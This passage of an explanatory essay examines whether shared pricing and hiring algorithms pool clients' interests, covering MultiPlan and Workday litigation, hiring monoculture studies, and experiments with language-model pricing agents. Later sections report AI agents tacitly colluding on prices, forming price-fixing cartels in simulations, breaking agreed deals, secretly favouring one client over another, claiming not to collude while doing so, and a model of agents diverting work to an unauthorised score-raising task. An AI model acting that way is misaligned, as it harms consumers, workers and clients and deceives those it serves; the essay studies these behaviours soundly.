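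In American health care, the buyers are insurers and the sellers are doctors and hospitals. An insurer negotiates prices in advance with the doctors in its network. When a patient sees a doctor outside the network, there is no agreed price, so the insurer has to decide how much of the bill to pay. Many insurers use software that recommends an amount, made by MultiPlan, which renamed itself Claritev in 2025.

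*MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers*, from HFMA, an association for health-care finance staff, reports that MultiPlan's fee depends on how far the payment falls below the original bill. MultiPlan therefore earns more whenever any insurer cuts a payment further. If a doctor charges $1,000 and the fee is 10% of the saving (an invented rate), MultiPlan earns $40 when the insurer pays $600 and $60 when it pays $400.

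This fee does not show that MultiPlan pools its clients, because an insurer acting alone also prefers to pay less. But if only one insurer cuts its payments, doctors may refuse its patients and treat those of an insurer that pays better. If all insurers cut their payments together, doctors lose that alternative. One insurer's low payments therefore save the others money, and pooled advice would count that saving and recommend a lower payment than own-client advice would. No study comparable to the conduct tests on rents or electricity has measured which kind of advice MultiPlan gives.

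Doctors and hospitals allege in hundreds of suits that the insurers agreed to cut payments together. They say that MultiPlan collected competitively sensitive information from roughly 700 health plans and used it in the pricing algorithm. According to the American Medical Association's *Physicians will get their day in court to challenge insurer price-fixing*, the original complaint alleges that MultiPlan had competed on out-of-network prices and then agreed to stop. The plaintiffs also say that in 2019 the company processed claims worth more than 80% of all commercial out-of-network payments. They put their losses at over $100 billion, a figure no court has tested.

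MultiPlan denies any conspiracy and says its figures are only recommendations. PYMNTS reports that the company also says its software uses publicly accessible data, not information shared among competitors. If that is true, it weakens the claim about confidential data, but a provider can optimize for its clients together using only public data.

Courts have so far treated the claims differently. In June 2025, Judge Matthew Kennelly in Chicago let the federal and state antitrust claims and the state consumer protection claims proceed but dismissed the unjust enrichment claims, according to Becker's *Federal judge greenlights provider lawsuits against MultiPlan*. In February 2026, a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of an anaesthesia practice's suit against UnitedHealthcare and MultiPlan. The court called using a vendor to offer lower payments a "run-of-the-mill business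 practice in the health insurance system", as quoted in *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). The notice comes from a similar case against a smaller company, Zelis, whose lawyers wanted the judge in that case to consider the ruling.

The Chicago litigation has since moved in the doctors' favour. On June 24, 2026, Kennelly refused to let the defendants argue that doctors had lost their right to sue by inflating their own bills, according to *MultiPlan Litigation Update June 2026* (2026) from the Colorado Medical Society, which is one of the plaintiffs. Two days later the court allowed plaintiffs in the test cases who had sued only MultiPlan to add 17 insurers as defendants. HFMA reports that 36 test cases are going forward, with trials projected for early 2028. The plaintiffs are seeking phone and text records, which might show contact between insurers but would not reveal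 the algorithm's objective.

### Why lower prices for clients may not reach the public

MultiPlan said in a statement published by BenefitsPRO (2025) that the lawsuits would only raise health-care costs for employers and patients. Lower payments to doctors could reduce insurance premiums, and an employer that pays its workers' medical claims itself would save money directly. But a buyer's saving reaches the public only if competition or a contract makes the buyer pass it on. An advertiser that pays 5 instead of 8 for a slot makes 3 more in profit and has no immediate reason to charge its customers less.

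Buyers may also push prices down so far that sellers supply less. Suppose each appointment with a doctor is worth $100 to insurers, and the number of appointments doctors offer each week equals the payment per appointment in dollars. Insurers that compete for doctors bid the payment up to $100, and patients get 100 appointments a week. Insurers that maximize their joint profit pay $50 and make $2,500 a week, and patients get 50 appointments. This could not happen in the three-bidder auction, because there was one slot to sell at any price.

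With medical bills, the patient may also have to pay what the insurer does not. In April 2025, MultiPlan told the court in its defence that lower insurance payments do not injure doctors who "can bill their patients for unpaid amounts". In the $1,000 example, cutting the insurer's payment from $600 to $400 would raise the patient's share from $400 to $600. The insurer would save $180 after MultiPlan's extra $20 fee. Even if it returned all of that to its members through lower premiums, patients as a group would be $20 worse off. If the doctor could not collect the extra $200 from the patient, or chose not to, the doctor would lose it instead.

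## What happens to applicants and workers when employers share a provider?

Employers buy labour, so a provider that optimized for all of them together would hold down pay, much as a pooled bidding agent holds down the price of an advertising slot. Most research on shared hiring software concerns a different harm, which can occur even if the software serves each employer separately. When many employers screen applicants with the same model, they can all reject a person whom the model misjudges.

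### One mistake, ten rejections

Suppose an applicant is qualified for jobs at ten employers, and each employer's screening has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the errors are independent, all ten reject her about 6 times in a million. If all ten use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, they all reject her 30% of the time. If five use one model and five use another, and the two models' errors are independent, all ten reject her 9% of the time.

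On average, three of the ten employers wrongly reject the applicant whether or not they share a model, but sharing concentrates the mistakes on fewer people. An applicant rejected by three employers still has seven chances, while one rejected by all ten has none. An auditor who checked one employer at a time would find the same 30% error rate everywhere and miss this concentration.

Researchers call this systemic exclusion. Bommasani and colleagues asked whether monoculture leads to it in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), and Toups and colleagues reported in 2023 that machine-learning systems already in use produced similar outcomes for the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues build on both studies in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They point out that earlier experiments did not use real résumés and job descriptions, and mostly tested older kinds of model.

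### A better ranking can lead to worse hires

Employers can lose from a shared model too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two employers that each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or buy a more accurate ranking from a single vendor that gives every buyer the same list. The employers then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

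Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the others are ordinary. Each employer's recruiters rank her first 70% of the time, independently of the other employers. The vendor's software ranks her first 85% of the time. When the recruiters or the software don't rank her first, they rank her near the bottom.

| Who uses the software | First employer hires her | Second employer hires her | Either hires her |
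|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
| First employer only | 55.3% | 40.3% | 95.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each employer does better using the software, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each is less likely to hire the applicant than if neither used it, because the second employer can no longer catch the first one's mistakes.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that produces this trap. They assume that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. They also assume that an employer that hires second does better when the employer ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. They measure "social welfare" by the quality of the people hired, so the measure leaves out how applicants fare. Both employers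 fill their jobs either way, and when they miss the outstanding applicant, someone else gets the job.

A pooled objective would avoid this trap. A provider that served both employers and maximized their combined value would tell one of them to rely on its own recruiters. That employer's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant would fall by 2.25 percentage points, while the other's would rise by 12.75. The applicant's chance of getting a job would rise from 85% to 95.5%. Any internalization weight λ above about 0.18 would justify the advice.

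The employers' loss also has a limit, because they can refuse the software. If it recognized the outstanding applicant less than about 82% of the time, an employer whose competitor used it would do better with its own recruiters. At worst, then, the chance that either employer hires her could fall from 91% to about 82%. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues more generally that giving employers the option of a common tool can do only modest harm to welfare if they choose rationally whether to adopt it. Its simulations cover employers that hire one after another and employers that fill ten jobs each at the same time.

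Those simulations also include a shared score that averages the estimates the employers would have made on their own. If ten employers' errors are independent and equally large, averaging cuts the typical error by about two thirds. A shared tool built this way keeps the benefit of several opinions, but an applicant whom the average underrates still gets the same low score at every employer that uses it.

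Other recent theory is also fairly reassuring about the total loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on this loss for one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically when employers respond strategically to the shared ranking instead of following it. For example, an employer that expects its competitors to pursue the top ten applicants could interview the next ten. But even a small total loss can fall almost entirely on a few people.

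### Why applicants as a group can gain

The calculation for ten employers leaves out the people hired in place of rejected applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) includes them by modelling a market with many applicants, many employers and a fixed number of jobs. Each employer makes an offer to everyone whose estimated quality is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Employers fill the same number of jobs whether or not they share a model, so the same number of applicants go without a job.

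A shared model changes who gets hired. When employers judge independently, an applicant needs only one of them to rate her highly. With enough employers, the strongest applicants almost always get at least one high rating, and employers as a group hire almost nobody else, even though each makes many mistakes. This holds only if very large errors are rare, as they are under a bell curve. When employers share a model, they all rely on the same estimate of each applicant, so they hire some weaker applicants over stronger ones.

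People who get jobs are better off with the shared model. An applicant who scores above the cutoff at one employer scores above it at all of them, so she can choose her favourite. If the employers judged her independently, she might get only one offer, from an employer she likes less. Sending more applications helps less under a shared model, which benefits people who cannot send many.

The shared model therefore gives a strong applicant a better chance of her first choice but also a greater risk of no job at all, so whether she prefers it depends partly on how much she fears unemployment. This analysis covers only one round of hiring. If the same software misjudges the same people every year, the risk of no job is much worse for them than it would be in a single round.

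Peng and Garg also assume that employers agree about what makes a good applicant. They expect monoculture to do more harm where employers want different things, because a shared score gives less weight to an applicant's fit with a particular firm. Their results do not cover racial or other biases that a shared model could spread.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

If employers used language models from different companies, an applicant whom one model misjudged might do well with another. Kim and colleagues tested this by asking 20 models from five companies to rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the pairs by hand, treated each model's departures from those ratings as errors, and compared the errors across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Whether two models came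 from the same company made no clear difference to the correlation, but more accurate models tended to make more similar errors.

The 0.65 figure probably overstates how often the models are wrong together. If the human rater misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same mistake. But the researchers found the same pattern on multiple-choice tests, which have definite right answers. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

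Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get none. When the employers used models chosen at random, about 20% got none. Mixing models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than a single model would, but far more than independent random rankings would.

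Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable. A random ranking includes people regardless of their qualifications, so it gives an accountant and a nurse the same chance of an interview for a nursing job. Twenty careful human recruiters would also reject many of the same people.

The team then simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers with one job each, and the results supported Peng and Garg. Applicants who found work ended up with employers they liked more when every employer used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers ranked people at random.

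However, employers did best when each used a recent model from one of the five companies, even though those models made more similar errors than models chosen at random. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity, so an employer has little reason to choose an unusual model for the sake of applicants whom the popular ones misjudge. The recent models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o mini and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, are now about two years old. Errors may have continued to converge as models became more accurate, but checking this would require a new test.

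### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California is testing whether Workday can be liable for how its screening tool, which many employers share, affects job applicants. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process applications. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs, citing testimony from a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

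Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use its screening tools, and that every one rejected him, some within hours. The 2024 figures imply about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, about one in 3,000 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. Among a million such applicants, that would be more than 300 people. Mobley's record is a reason to examine the software, but it isn't enough to show that the software caused the rejections.

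The case concerns discrimination, not pooling. The plaintiffs argue that Workday's tools have a disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. They do not need to prove intent, and BIN reports that the judge rejected claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not that it was his prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

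The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes two of the tools. Candidate Skills Match rates how well an applicant's skills match the job posting as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that the other, Workday Assessment Connector, can learn that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI features. If the allegation is true, the tool harms applicants by following each employer's own preferences too closely, which is the opposite of pooling.

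In that May 2025 order, Judge Rita Lin allowed the plaintiffs to notify applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. Workday had argued that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin held that the applicants still shared the central question of whether the recommendation system disadvantages older people. Workday also speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, and Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination "is not a basis for denying notice".

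In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. On September 14, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. The proposed classes cover alleged discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain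 no ages.

If employers do configure the features differently, their errors should coincide less than the ten-employer arithmetic assumes. Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This point is weaker because most applications end that way regardless. A useful comparison would measure how often each set of employers rejected older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

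Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

### Sharing out candidates and setting pay

A pooled provider could reduce competition for workers in two ways: by recommending lower pay or by dividing candidates among employers. The two-landlord example also works for pay. Suppose two hospitals use the same software to set nurses' wages, and each nurse's work is worth 100 to either hospital. The number of nurses who work at hospital i is

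n_i = 2w_i − w_j

where w_i is its own wage and w_j is the other hospital's. The hospital earns 100 − w_i on each nurse. This margin plays the same role as the rent did for the landlords, and the algebra is identical. Own-client advice is a wage of 66.7, at which the two hospitals together employ 133 nurses. Fully pooled advice is a wage of 50, at which they employ 100. As on the landlords' street, pooling earns the two clients 556 more between them and costs the outsiders, here the nurses, 1,944.

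The provider could also reduce pay without recommending any wage. Suppose an applicant earns 50 in her current job and would be worth 100 to one employer and 80 to another. If both want to hire her, they bid her pay up to about 80. If the provider recommends her only to the first, that employer can hire her for just over 50. She loses almost 30, which the employer gains. As in the ad auction, the losing bidder loses nothing, so any λ above zero justifies hiding her from the second employer. She would see one offer and one rejection, which would not look unusual.

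This would undo the advantage that Peng and Garg find for applicants under a shared model, where everyone the model rates highly receives several offers. Monoculture and pooling should therefore leave opposite patterns in hiring records. Monoculture makes employers want the same people, while pooling would spread those people across employers so that few of them have competing offers. Spreading alone would not prove pooling, because an own-client provider might also steer an employer away from applicants who are likely to go elsewhere. Evidence that pay also fell would strengthen the case for pooling.

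Neither the hiring studies above nor the Workday litigation shows a model built to maximize value across employers. Shared pay data would not prove that such a model exists, just as shared rent data did not. For example, a hospital may learn from a pay survey that it pays less than its competitors and raise wages.

Pooled pay could also be harder to detect than pooled rents. Growing demand could not easily explain why rents rose while occupancy fell. Pooled pay would lower both wages and employment, but so would an ordinary fall in employers' demand for workers. Vacancies might help to distinguish the two, since an employer that holds down pay still wants more workers at that pay, unlike one with less work to do.

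A common provider might also affect wages through the work its AI does. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that each give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score, so it divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises the score, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Useful AI work makes workers more productive, so firms want to hire more of them and wages rise. An agent that serves one small firm treats wages as unaffected by its choices.

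In one extension, Pinter lets a "common controller" direct the agents of many firms and maximize the sum of those firms' business income and the agents' scores. More useful work at its client firms raises the wages they all pay, so the controller discounts the business return on useful work by labour's share of output times its own share of firms. If labour's share is 60% and the controller serves half the firms, the discount is 30%. This makes the unauthorised task more attractive, and workers' wages fall as the controller shifts capacity to that task.

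The controller also has a reason to divert less capacity from useful work. In Pinter's model, the more capacity agents divert, the greater the chance of a disaster that destroys part of every firm's income. A small agent ignores its own contribution to that risk, but a controller with many clients counts the harm to all of them. This effect can outweigh the effect on wages, so giving one controller more clients may either increase or reduce the diversion.

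Of these hiring and labour models, the extension comes closest to a pooled objective, but it does not describe a provider that sets pay or assigns candidates. Firms still compete for workers after the controller has chosen how to use the AI. The wage effect also depends on the agents' misaligned goal. In the example above, even a controller that served every firm would discount useful work by only 60%, so it would still devote all its capacity to useful work if it gained nothing from the unauthorised task.

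## Can a general-purpose AI model pool its clients without being told to?

Businesses have begun to set prices with general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not build these models to set rents. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Even if nobody instructs a general-purpose model to maximize its clients' total profit, the way its provider measures results can be enough to make it give pooled advice.

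### The size of a trial sets the objective

Suppose both landlords on the two-landlord street charge 33.3, and their provider wonders whether the rents it recommends are too low. It could raise one landlord's rent to 37.5 and watch that landlord's profit, or raise the rents of all its clients in the city. The figures below come from the street's demand equation, not from a trial on real clients.

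| Trial | Profit of a landlord in the trial | Neighbour's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| One landlord charges 37.5 | 2,188 | 2,361 |
| Both charge 37.5 | 2,344 | 2,344 |

A provider that runs trials client by client will conclude that the increase was a mistake and leave rents at 33.3, while one that runs them city by city will conclude that it was an improvement and keep testing higher rents until it stops at 50. Both providers judge the advice by the profit of the client who received it, but the client-by-client trials lead to an internalization weight λ of 0 and the citywide trials to a λ of 1.

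Trials of intermediate size give intermediate weights. Suppose a city has many landlords, and each trial changes a landlord's rent together with the rents of a share s of that landlord's competitors. Suppose also that the provider compares the results with a similar city where nothing changed. Repeated trials then settle at a rent of 100/(3 − s), the formula for pooled advice with s in place of λ. If the trials cover half of each landlord's competitors, the rent settles at 40.

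What the software learns also depends on the comparison group. If the provider raises one landlord's rent on the two-landlord street and uses the neighbour as the control, the increase seems to cost the landlord 174 instead of 35, because the neighbour gained from it. Software that learned from this comparison would cut rents to 25, below the competitive level, as if λ were −1. In a large city this distortion mostly cancels out, because landlords inside and outside the trial face about the same mix of raised and unchanged rents, and the software settles on a rent of 33.3.

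Statisticians call these spillovers interference. A standard remedy is to give the treatment to whole markets or towns instead of individuals, which shows what would happen if everybody received it. That is useful to know about a vaccine, but with rents it is what the members of a cartel would want to know. A careful analyst could therefore follow the standard advice and produce pooled software without thinking about competition.

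A provider may also run a citywide trial by accident. If it updates its software for every client on the same day and compares profits before and after, a version that recommends 37.5 will look better than one that recommends 33.3.

As with the rent software, past data in which rents rose together can have a similar effect, and retraining can strengthen it. Suppose a neighbour's rent has usually risen by half a unit whenever a landlord's rent rose by one. A model that predicts a building's number of tenants from its own rent alone will estimate that an increase of one unit drives away 1.5 tenants, when the true figure is 2, and it will recommend 40. Once both landlords follow the model, their rents will move together more closely, and retraining on the new data will push the recommendation towards 50. Including the neighbour's rent would avoid the problem, as long as the two rents sometimes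 moved separately.

Errors of this kind may be a more realistic danger than sophisticated strategy. Ershov and Lyons (2025), in *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors*, collected pricing algorithms from freelance programmers on the website Upwork and from a language model. On average, both sources produced simpler code than the self-learning algorithms that theorists study. Misspecified models of demand posed the biggest threat of prices above the competitive level, and a prompt that drew programmers' attention to economic fundamentals helped them match competitive prices. Such an error can raise prices as a pooled objective would, even when the programmer meant to serve one client.

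Developers of general-purpose models usually reward each response separately. Fish and colleagues describe the later phase of training as maximizing people's expected satisfaction with the response to each prompt. Such training resembles a client-by-client trial, because a landlord who rates advice about one building has no reason to consider the neighbour's profit. The objective would change if a developer trained many copies of a model in a simulated economy and rewarded each copy for the average profit of all the copies.

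### Language models that avoid price wars

Fish and colleagues tested how language models set prices when each works for a single firm. Two firms sold similar products for 300 periods. In each period, a separate agent for each firm saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profit, then chose a price. The instructions were to maximize the firm's long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

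The competitive price in this market was 1.47, and the price that maximized the firms' joint profit was 1.92. OpenAI's GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price under both prompts tested. When the researchers told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability", profits were close to the joint maximum. When they instead pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79.

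Under the experiment's demand formula, two firms charging 1.79 each are pricing as if λ were about 0.66. A conduct test that ignored possible retaliation would therefore indicate substantial pooling, even though each agent's instructions concerned only its own firm's profit and neither agent could see the other firm's profit.

The agents' notes suggest that they feared retaliation. In each period, an agent wrote down plans for the next. The researchers replaced some of these plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and reran parts of the experiment. The agents then raised their prices by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the markup at the joint-profit price. They also tended to follow a competitor's price cuts and increases with their own. This is evidence of restraint by agents that each serve one firm, but not evidence that either agent valued the other's profit.

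The instructions could also change the outcome for buyers. Two GPT-4 agents bid against each other for an item they valued equally. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

### People who can refuse the algorithm

An algorithm can sustain high prices only if clients use it and follow its advice. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, gave 200 laboratory participants that choice, while another 100 set prices without an algorithm. Pairs of participants sold identical products to 60 simulated customers who would pay up to 4, and the cheaper seller won all the sales. The algorithm had learned by playing against other algorithms, each trained to maximize its own long-run profit. It charged 4, dropped to 1 if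 the competitor undercut it, and returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1.

Sellers who could choose whether to use the algorithm saw the average profits from an earlier study, in which the experimenter had decided who used it. Each seller earned 2,120 if both used it and 1,313 if neither did. If only one used it, that seller earned 1,190 and the other 1,577. Sellers therefore had a strong reason to use the algorithm, as long as the other seller did too.

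In the new experiment, participants played five games with changing partners. Half of those offered the collusive algorithm could let it set all their prices for a game, and the other half could get recommendations and override them. The algorithm made the market more competitive. By the last game, the average market price was 3.12 without it, 2.72 where participants could hand over pricing, and 2.22 where they could override its recommendations.

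When participants could let an algorithm set their prices, two sellers who both did so earned 120 each per round. When only one did, that seller averaged 57 and the other 95. In about a third of these mixed markets, the person without the algorithm undercut it, waited out the punishment and undercut it again. These participants averaged 105 a round, though they could have earned 120 by charging 4. The seller using the algorithm earned about 21. Normann and colleagues think these participants cared more about beating their opponent than about the extra money. Participants who could override the algorithm's recommendations often did so during a punishment, which delayed the return to high prices.

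The experiment shows that restraint can be learned and that clients can easily disrupt it. Professional landlords may be less willing than laboratory participants to give up money to beat a rival. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a provider's effect on the market from simulations in which every client obeys.

### Does using the same model raise prices?

If general-purpose models pooled their clients, prices should be higher when competitors use the same model than when they use different ones. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects* with the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Four firms, again each with its own agent, competed for 200 periods in a market like Fish and colleagues'. Lee measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the joint maximum.

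| Models in the market | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini agents | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 0.24 |
| Four GPT agents | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

Single-model markets averaged 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with one of each model scored significantly below the single-model average, as we would expect from pooling. But a market split between Gemini and Claude scored higher than either model on its own, which pooling cannot explain. Lee attributes the differences to how particular models tend to behave. Lee also cites experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of agents from one provider colluded no more strongly than pairs from two providers.

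Copies of one model clearly shared a starting price. All 220 Gemini agents opened at 3.00, and all 220 Claude agents at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, far above the 2.05 that would have maximized joint profit, and each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable, cooperative outcome. A provider that was pooling its clients would have cut the price, so these agents were only making the same mistake.

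Jo and colleagues' result on personalized discounts also concerns correlation. They point out that firms can make correlated errors because they build on similar pre-trained models, even if they don't buy a finished product from the same company. Whether this benefits the firms depends on how closely customers compare prices. Suppose the full price is twice the discounted one and three quarters of customers would pay it. If fewer than a third of those customers still buy at the full price when they see both prices, Jo and colleagues' formula implies that firms earn more with correlated algorithms, as long as both firms follow them. A firm that charges full price to a customer who shops around risks losing the sale to a cheaper competitor, but not if the competitor's software makes the same judgement.

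### Copies that expect to choose alike

Own-client advice can also turn into pooled advice because of what a model assumes about its copies. If the only possible rents on the two-landlord street were 37.5 and 50, the landlords would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would earn more by charging 37.5 whatever the other did, but both would earn more if they both charged 50 than if they both charged 37.5. An adviser who knows that a copy of itself is advising the neighbour might reason that the copy will reach the same conclusion, so if it recommends 50, the neighbour will likely charge 50 too. This reasoning follows what philosophers call evidential decision theory. Its main competitor, causal decision theory, rejects the reasoning because one adviser's choice does not cause the other's.

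In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all but the oldest model chose the selfish option almost every time. When it did, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

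The models that cooperated mostly explained their choice as the best way to maximize their own payoff, and they rarely mentioned the two players' total welfare. Kundu and colleagues formalize this with a value b, the probability that the other player will make the same change of strategy. On the two-landlord street, an adviser who serves one landlord but reasons in this way will settle on a rent of

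p = 100/(3 − b)

The similarity value affects the recommended rent in the same way as λ, though the adviser gives no weight to the neighbour's profit. If the neighbour switched to an unrelated adviser, b would fall to zero and the recommended rent would fall with it, just as it would under a pooled objective. The two approaches can still lead to different recommendations when clients are in different positions. A pooled service would hold back one client's battery to protect other clients' profits even if they would never return the favour, whereas an adviser relying on similarity would do so only if its own client gained from everyone following the same policy.

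These experiments come closest to showing that a model will treat its copies' clients as allies without being told to. But the researchers had to bring up similarity, and cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players. Some models also responded to meaningless signals. Gemini and Claude cooperated when given similarity scores that were random noise, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A landlord might have a similar effect by mentioning that the building next door uses the same assistant, but Kundu and colleagues did not test pricing advice.

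### One model for the buyer and the seller

A buyer and a seller may also use the same assistant. The price then only moves money from one client to the other, so a fully pooled service would optimize for whether a worthwhile deal goes through, not for the price.

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and mid-size models pairs of opposing roles in a single prompt, with no rule about which took priority. When the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of answers took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 62% leaned towards the buyer. Across all eight kinds of conflict in the study, the models said the roles were incompatible in 72% of cases when asked directly, but in only 22% of their answers to ordinary tasks. A seller who relied on such a model could lose money without learning that it was also working for the buyer.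 Consistently leaning towards one client fails to serve both, and differs from maximizing their combined gain.

An assistant would probably represent the two sides in separate conversations. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) offers a useful test of whether shared training makes such agents go easy on each other. It describes a model trained to bargain against itself, with buyer and seller sharing the same added layer of training. When the researchers paired it with an untrained opponent, it pushed prices down as a buyer and up as a seller, so sharing the training had not made it bargain less hard for its own side.

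The number of completed deals is more ambiguous evidence. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that models other than GPT-4o mini generally closed more deals with opponents from the same model series. A pooled objective could produce this pattern, but so could a shared bargaining style that makes offers easier to predict.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for the company's employees for a week, with an agent on each side of every trade. The 69 participants completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Sellers represented by Opus, a stronger Claude model, earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, which are noticeable differences given an average price of about $22. They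 suggest that each agent bargained for its own side, since agents maximizing only the combined gain would have had no reason to use their skill to move the price.

### What is known about deployed assistants

Recent models sometimes fix prices openly when they can talk to competitors. In business simulations described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But agents can collude without sharing a provider. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from three different companies, coordinated prices by email while running competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, as an agent looking after its own business might.

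None of these experiments tests whether a deployed assistant changes its advice to one business because a competitor is also a customer. A direct test would hold the competitor's prices and all the available information constant and change only which company's model the competitor used. Lee's comparison of single-model and mixed markets comes close, but the competitors' behaviour changed along with their models.

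An assistant that advises each business in a separate conversation normally cannot see who its other clients are or what they earn, so it would struggle to pool them deliberately. Pooling can still arise through training, because the developer's measurements can reward restraint even if the model never identifies two clients as competitors. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of later training so that training would not become an indirect channel between competing firms, but they leave open whether this is a real concern.

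Asking the assistant whether it pools its clients would not settle the question. When asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion, GPT-4 replied that it would not, yet pricing agents built on GPT-4 charged well above the competitive level. The developer's records would be better evidence. They would show whether the developer rewarded the model for one client's results or for many clients' combined results, and whether its trials changed the advice given to single clients or to whole markets.

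## What does the law forbid, and do its remedies reach the objective?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute behind most lawsuits over shared pricing software, bans agreements that restrain trade. American competition law has no rule about what an algorithm may maximize. A landlord who decides alone to charge 50 breaks no law, and neither does a neighbour who sees that rent and matches it. An algorithm with a pooled objective can therefore raise rents as much as a cartel would and still be legal, unless someone can show an agreement behind it.

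Courts treat price fixing between competitors as illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the defendant cannot argue that it was harmless or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition in a defined market and lets the defendant respond with benefits such as better forecasts. Providers of pricing software can nearly always point to a real benefit, so the choice of standard can decide a case.

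### Three routes to harm

Of Harrington's three routes to harm, Section 1 deals best with a price-fixing agreement, less well with an information exchange, and worst with a provider acting alone.

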